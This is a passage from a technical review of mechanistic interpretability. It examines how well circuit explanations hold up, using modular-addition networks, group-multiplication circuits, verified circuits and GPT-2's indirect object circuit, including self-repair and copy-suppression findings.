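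They also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change to a single run, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, once with an activation replaced and once without, and compare the answers. Claims phrased in terms of concepts are harder to verify. To check that the model would have refused if it had "recognised the request as harmful", a researcher must know which activations amount to that recognition and what else to hold fixed, which again requires an alignment map.

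In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. Papers often reported patching results with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure depends on how one reads those words, because the study assigned common verbs to the levels of the ladder and many researchers may use them loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

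They ask researchers to state which interventions they allow and which rival explanations would produce the same results. When the alignment map is unrestricted, as in the case Sutter and colleagues describe, the rivals include every algorithm for the task that fits into the network. Allowing only linear maps rules out an unknown number of these algorithms, and even in very small networks more than one algorithm can pass the same causal tests.

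## Small networks that can be analysed completely

The strongest evidence that trained networks can carry out recognisable algorithms comes from very small networks, with one or two layers, trained on a single mathematical task. Such a task may have only a few thousand possible inputs, so researchers can test an explanation on all of them. They can also read the weights directly instead of inferring everything from patching.

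### Adding numbers by adding angles

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 gives 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It has four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons, and it outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, and it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

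Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and looks for the answer whose angle matches. It does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
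   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
   and add up the results for all the frequencies.

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

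The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 has an angle of 1,400/113 turns, which is 44/113 of a turn, or about 140°, after removing the whole turns. The number 50 has an angle of 22/113 of a turn, about 70°, so the summed angle is 66/113 of a turn, about 210°. The candidate 37 has exactly this angle and scores 1. The candidate 45 has an angle of 65/113 of a turn and scores 0.998, so this frequency alone barely separates the two. At frequency 35, however, 45 is almost opposite 37 on the circle and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

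The weights fit this account closely. The embedding contains only six frequencies of any size, and later layers use five of them. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues measured what the MLP block sends along the cosine direction for frequency 14, they found approximately

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

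The identity in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss (a measure of the network's error), while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%. In a more demanding test, they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. This supports the claim about what these neurons compute, whereas ordinary ablation would have shown only that they matter. Keeping only the parts of the MLP activations that correspond to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) reduced the loss by 77%.

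Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it had only the five frequencies. This score began to improve well before the network got better at pairs it hadn't seen. The circuit therefore formed gradually, and the sudden improvement on unseen pairs came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

Related algorithms appear in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures combines periodic features through the same identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the idea to multiplication modulo a prime, which becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is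 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the network again uses only a few frequencies. Earlier researchers had used coordinates that suit addition, in which networks trained on multiplication seemed to use every frequency, and took this as a sign of a different and less interpretable algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because an attention head multiplies what it reads at each position by a weight that depends on the input. To see what happens without input-dependent attention weights, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Both learned the task perfectly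 and placed the numbers on circles.

Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm described above the clock. They found that the network with constant attention used a different one, which they call the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices. An MLP block can find the right one with absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which turns half the summed angle into the whole of it. The scores for a candidate c are then:

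clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies avoids this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, it was 32.8% accurate, and with three circles it was 91.4% accurate. The network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three.

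Two other tests distinguished the networks. With only one circle left in place, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The second test used gradients to compare how a small change to each of the two embedding vectors affects a logit. The effects are the same in the pizza, where only the sum of the vectors matters, but generally differ in the clock. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%.

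Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers of different widths, with attention set at various points between constant and ordinary. Networks with strong attention tended to learn clocks, while those with weak attention tended to learn pizzas. Wider networks needed stronger attention before clocks appeared, perhaps because extra width makes the MLP block more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks seemed to use a clock at some frequencies and a pizza at others. By a strict measure of circularity, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study, so a complete explanation of one network is weak evidence of how most networks do modular addition.

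Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms in practice. They start from the finding that the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron learns during training. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency trace out a disc, which is the set of midpoints in the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the inputs trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock would require a plain circle, which can't arise in either case.

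They trained hundreds of networks, with both ordinary and constant attention, and found that the shifts were nearly always equal. They also downloaded a clock network that Zhong's team had published. It had the pizza's disc, and its neurons were most active when a and b were close together, which the team had considered a sign of the pizza.

This is good evidence that attention in the supposed clock networks does not finish adding the angles before the MLP block starts, but it doesn't make the two kinds of network identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined activations on actual pairs of input numbers, while the gradient test measures how a network would respond if its embedding vectors were shifted slightly from the values they take for those inputs. Two networks can agree on every actual input and still differ on the gradient test. Whether they carry out the same algorithm depends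 on which interventions a description of the algorithm must predict correctly.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give a more abstract description that covers both. They compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to an evenly spaced set, and the only number in both sets is 10.

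A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to provide such sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that each neuron instead responds to numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and that the network finds the answer where several of these sets overlap. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The frequency counts in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs fit this. They regard the clock and the pizza as two implementations of the same algorithm. Their template supports a general prediction that the more detailed accounts don't make, but it doesn't specify how any particular network combines a and b.

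### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where each element has one that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five items form another group, called S5, whose rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of several groups and proposed a single algorithm for all of them.

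The algorithm relies on representations. In group theory, a representation ρ gives each element a matrix, chosen so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c as

score(c) = trace(ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

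Chughtai and colleagues supported this with the same kinds of evidence as the modular addition study. In a network trained on S5, the scores from two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings occupied 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly the number required by those two representations, one of which has a single number for each element and the other a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference.

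"A Toy Model of Universality" reports similar patterns across seven mathematical groups and in both MLPs and transformers. However, which representations a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting weights. The paper calls this weak universality, meaning that networks share a type of algorithm but not the particular circuits.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same architecture and task but came to a different conclusion. It found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. One coset of S5, for example, contains all the rearrangements that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

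Suppose a network has to determine whether two rearrangements, one after the other, have this effect. The one that happens first moves the item from place 5 to some place j. The later one takes whatever is in some place m and moves it to place 1. The answer is yes if j and m are the same. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that adds two numbers to check this:

| Place (j or m) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
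|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero only if j equals m. The neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, so its output is zero for either a match or a negative total. A partner neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the total is negative. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, the network can identify any rearrangement of five items.

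To decide between the two accounts, Stander and colleagues needed tests on which they differ. Several of the original results do not separate them. Stander's team proves that a network which counts shared cosets will also produce logits that correlate with the traces, so the fit to the logits is what both accounts predict. Ablations identify much the same weights as important under either account. Other results favour cosets:

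- In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6 (rearrangements of six items), more than 99% of neurons had values that grouped by coset to some degree. For most, the values were almost constant within each coset. Matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this.
- Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. For neurons that shared only the type of subgroup, and often the same representation, it was about zero.
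- Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. If the neurons check for cosets, this is what should happen, because one neuron can then do the work of a pair.
- Reversing the signs of the values from one input reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%. The coset account predicts both results, since the totals for matching places remain zero only if both signs change.

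Stander and colleagues also looked for matrix multiplication and found it only for the representation that assigns a single number to each element. The absolute-value result is the most convincing, because the improvement follows from the details of one account and would be a strange coincidence under the other.

Later work has kept the cosets but not settled every detail. McCracken and colleagues say the finding refutes the single algorithm that Chughtai's team proposed, and they regard their own overlapping sets as a looser form of coset that also covers modular addition. The coset account supports their broader theory, so their judgement is not entirely independent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, offer another description, the ρ-set circuit, and test it with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation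 of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work than checking every input. This test is demanding because an explanation that leaves out too much yields a weak guarantee or none.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In the disputes over modular addition and S5, researchers compared a few proposed explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search through the possible explanations systematically. Their main example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

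They applied two strategies that together cover most interpretability research. "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interprets its parts, as in most work on language models. "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for that algorithm's variables, as distributed alignment search does.

Using the where-then-what approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the observed activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

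For what-then-where, they counted 56 formulas for XOR that could fit into a network of this depth, and tested two of them:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both passed with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Together they fitted the network in 159 ways, each assigning the intermediate gates to different neurons or ranges of activation.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to fit an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

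The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps doesn't explain these counts, because Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of neurons. The counts are high partly because they didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit may be counted again with a useless neuron added. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, even with random noise added to each example, so testing on them rules out few explanations, whereas S5 has 14,400 pairs of elements. The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. Counting non-minimal circuits can't explain why two different formulas for XOR both passed the interchange test perfectly.

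Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it's enough that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, and several explanations may do that equally well. They conclude that the present criteria are too weak for researchers who want to know what the network really does. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node. They suggest combining several kinds of test and using stricter forms of causal abstraction, which would have to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable, and point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

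That comparison fits only some of the rival explanations. No experiment can distinguish the two formulations of mechanics, but the matrix and coset accounts of S5 passed many of the same tests and still made different predictions about what would happen if an absolute value replaced the ReLU. Explanations that place a gate in different neurons may also differ in their predictions for interventions that nobody has tried. If many explanations pass one test, that is a reason to run another. The pragmatic view seems right if two accounts make the same predictions for every possible intervention.

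### Circuits with provable guarantees

Ordinary tests of a circuit are also weak because they check only a finite sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use neural network verifiers, programs that can prove a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a continuous region.

They offer three kinds of guarantee. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's output for every input within a small distance of the sample inputs. To prove this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. Patching robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance for any values of the ablated components that some input in a chosen region could produce. This removes the arbitrary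 choice between setting those components to zero and setting them to their averages. The third guarantee is minimality, which comes in several strengths.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate minimality with a toy model that has six components, whose outputs it combines with XOR:

v1 = x2, v2 = x1, v3 = x1, v4 = x1 XOR x2, v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0

Everything except v1 cancels out, so the model always outputs x2. The circuit made up of v1, v2 and v3 also outputs x2, and removing any one of the three breaks it, so it counts as minimal if components are tested one at a time. But v2 and v3 cancel each other, so removing both leaves v1, which works alone. A stronger standard requires that no combination of components can be removed without breaking the circuit, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the model.

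More than one circuit can meet even the standard that tests every combination. The pair v2 and v4 outputs x2 with no unnecessary part, as do three other pairs. Only v1 meets the strongest standard here, but other models could have several circuits tied for smallest.

The experiments used image classifiers from verification research. The components were single neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) for the other datasets. The table compares circuits from an ordinary search, which checks sampled inputs, with circuits from a search that requires proof of input robustness. A circuit is robust if it stays within the tolerance throughout the regions around its sample images.

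| Dataset | Robust circuits, ordinary search | Robust circuits, proof required | Average components (ordinary, proof) | Average time (ordinary, proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.2 s, 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.3 s, 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.1 s, 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 s, 180 s |

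Most circuits from the ordinary search failed on some image very close to one they had passed on. The circuits with a guarantee were only slightly larger, so the failures came from leaving out a few components that matter for nearby images. Many circuits also failed when tested by patching. Depending on the dataset, 33% to 63% of the circuits that passed under zero or mean ablation remained faithful under every replacement value in the chosen region.

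These proofs strengthen the localisation claim for the regions they cover. They don't extend to images further away, even of the same kind of object, and they don't show what the components compute. The method also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Finding each CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes on average, in a network far smaller than a modern language model. A small distance between inputs makes sense for pixels but has no obvious equivalent for sentences, where changing one word can change the right answer.

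## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text and accepts any text as input, so nobody can check an explanation of it on every input, which researchers did for the networks that add numbers. The best-known attempt to explain part of it is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. They built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

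### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each step, they used path patching to find the heads that directly influenced the ones they had already found. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with the original names swapped for three unrelated ones.

They first patched each head's direct path to the logits and found that three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raised the logit difference. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the final word, "to", these heads attended mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three the name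 mover heads. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, also attended to names but lowered the logits of those names.

The researchers then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four earlier heads that mattered. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. S1 is the first mention of John and S2 is the second.

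The S-inhibition heads attend to S2 but pass on information about S1, so earlier heads must have put that information at S2. Another round of patching found two groups that do this. Duplicate token heads attend from S2 back to S1. Induction heads attend from S2 to the word after S1. They rely on previous token heads, which store the preceding word at each position, so that an induction head at the second "John" can find the word that followed the first. In ordinary text, induction heads predict that the same word will follow again, but in the IOI circuit their output marks where John was first mentioned.

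| Class | Heads | What they do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
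| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to produce "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The circuit has 26 heads, although Wang and colleagues gave the number as 28 in an early abstract. They matched the main classes of heads to the three steps of the proposed algorithm. The duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads exclude it, and the name movers output the remaining name.

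### What the S-inhibition heads carry

The most direct evidence for the middle step comes from an experiment on the S-inhibition heads. Their signal could identify a name ("avoid John") or a position ("avoid the first of the two names"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name as the original, but John's first mention now comes after Mary's. Patching from this sentence keeps the name signal and reverses the position signal. The table gives the logit difference for all six combinations.

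| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position was enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing only the name reduced the preference for "Mary" by half. A simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

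Here each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, and less so the name itself. The position seems to be relative, since patching from sentences with a longer opening made no difference. Mueller and colleagues note that this experiment did not locate the two signals separately within the heads' activations, and they made doing so a test for methods that search for causal variables.

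These results support the claim that the S-inhibition heads control the choice of name. They don't show whether what matters is the name's repetition or its role as giver, because the repeated name is also the giver in the altered sentences too. The evidence for repetition comes from heads earlier in the circuit. When the researchers patched the duplicate token and induction heads with a changed position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to repeats in sequences of random tokens, which have no giver.

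### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With all the other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was about 0.46 below the full model's, so Wang and colleagues put its faithfulness at 87%. They left the MLP blocks running throughout. Removing every MLP block except the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the model needs these blocks for the task, even though the circuit includes no account of what they do.

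The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the less clear-cut members of other classes. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but it was less complete. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both the circuit and the model, the simpler circuit fell well short of the model's performance, while the full circuit stayed close to it.

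The full circuit did much worse when tested with a greedy search for damaging sets of heads. The gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, a mix that offers no obvious explanation of what the circuit is missing. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps on this test.

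All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but some barely did. After the researchers removed the name movers and negative heads, removing head 9.0 or head 11.9 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's 3.56.

### When both names are repeated

If GPT-2 uses the three-step algorithm, it should have no preference between the two names when both occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting short sentences such as "Mary had a good day." The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John had no such effect, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible. They presented the result as a practical use of the circuit, which had led them to prompts that cause errors. But the algorithm doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name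 on 77% of these prompts.

In 2024, another group of researchers ran both the circuit and the full model on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object (Mary) twice, and their TripleIO prompts three times.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
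| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit did about as well on TripleIO as on the original prompts. It should have failed on the last two sets of prompts if it carried out the algorithm, and its score should have fallen with the model's if it reproduced what the model does.

The researchers traced this to the way they had tested the circuit, and called the effect S2 hacking. It happens in five steps:

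1. The circuit specifies positions as well as heads. It includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John".
2. In the full model, these heads also respond to the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then pick up signals about both names, and the preference for "Mary" weakens.
3. To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. This includes the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "Mary", where average activations replace the signal that her name is a repeat.
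4. The S-inhibition heads now receive a repeat signal only for John, so they turn the name movers away from him alone.
5. The name movers attend to "Mary" and raise her logit.

The researchers, not the circuit, determined which repeated name to discard by ablating the heads everywhere except S2, which is the giver's position in every prompt. A third "Mary" makes no difference because the ablation also removes the repeat signal at that position.

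They also searched for new circuits on the new prompts. Both reused every head from the original circuit. The edge overlap with the original was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the differences were mainly additional input connections.

This is good evidence that the localisation claim extends to these two variations, since a fresh search found the same heads. Other wordings might change the circuit more. The original circuit's high scores are not further evidence, because the ablation supplied part of the answer.

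The proposed algorithm doesn't fully describe how GPT-2 does the task. The logit difference on DoubleIO is 2.118, far from the predicted zero, so the model must have some other way to tell the giver from the receiver. Repetition still matters, because the preference for "Mary" weakens each time her name appears again. This looks more like an adjustable penalty on repeated names than a rule that deletes them. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of both names on such prompts, but their analysis didn't cover what happens next.

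### Heads that take over

The backup heads complicate the localisation claim. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the altered model and found that other heads now contributed to the answer. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and didn't already belong to another class. In the intact model, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to John.

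Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the total change in that logit after ablating the head. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

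The problem is worse when researchers ablate components one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also proved that a method using only each component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

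To fix this, they ablate each head with and without the name movers in place, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are gone. They scored the ranking by the probability that it places a random backup head above a random non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.941, while the best of the usual measures from the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular. Researchers still need to know which heads to remove before they can use the method.

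Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads exist because of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. When they ablated a whole attention layer on prompts about facts, later layers restored up to about 70% of the lost logit, with the strongest effect in the middle of the network. Some of the recovery came from another attention layer contributing more. The rest came from MLP blocks that normally reduce the leading answer's logit and now reduced it less. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

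Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair after removing a single head is common on ordinary text in several model families, but it is usually partial and varies greatly from one token to the next. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, even if no other component takes over the removed head's function.

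Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the components involved don't switch on at all. They vary an earlier component's signal gradually instead of deleting it, and fit a straight line to a later component's contribution:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the earlier signal is normal, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is what the later component contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 0.3 and γ is −0.5. The later component then contributes −0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 once the signal is gone. It was counteracting the earlier component all along, and the ablation only removed the signal it was responding to, though the increase looks like a backup switching on. The contribution of a backup that switched on after a failure would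 instead stay constant until the signal had weakened to some point, and then rise.

In four larger models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components followed such a line, although 16 of those reinforced the earlier signal. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on the IOI task. Seven followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal. Ten heads are too few to rule out real backups, but the test does show that a head's response to ablation is a poor guide to what it normally does. Many components may oppose each other in intact models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

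### A head with a broader job

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name. They guessed that it helps the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role, not specific to names.

McDougall and colleagues illustrate what they call copy suppression with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the copied word is the right answer, so the head seems to work against the task.

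The weights support this account across most of GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting a token, the head's weights direct its attention most strongly to that same token. When the researchers disabled everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The label "negative name mover" is accurate for IOI prompts, but it gives no reason to expect the head to do anything in a sentence without names.

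Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the IOI circuit. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculate that this accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers aren't copying it.

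Other labels may also be too narrow. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weights into small components and examines which ones matter on an IOI prompt. At the final "to", where the S-inhibition heads act, it finds components that promote female and male pronouns. A component in a name mover favours female names over male ones. Gender alone distinguishes John from Mary, so part of what looks like removal of a repeated name could be a choice between genders. Testing prompts with same-gender pairs of names separately would show how much this matters.

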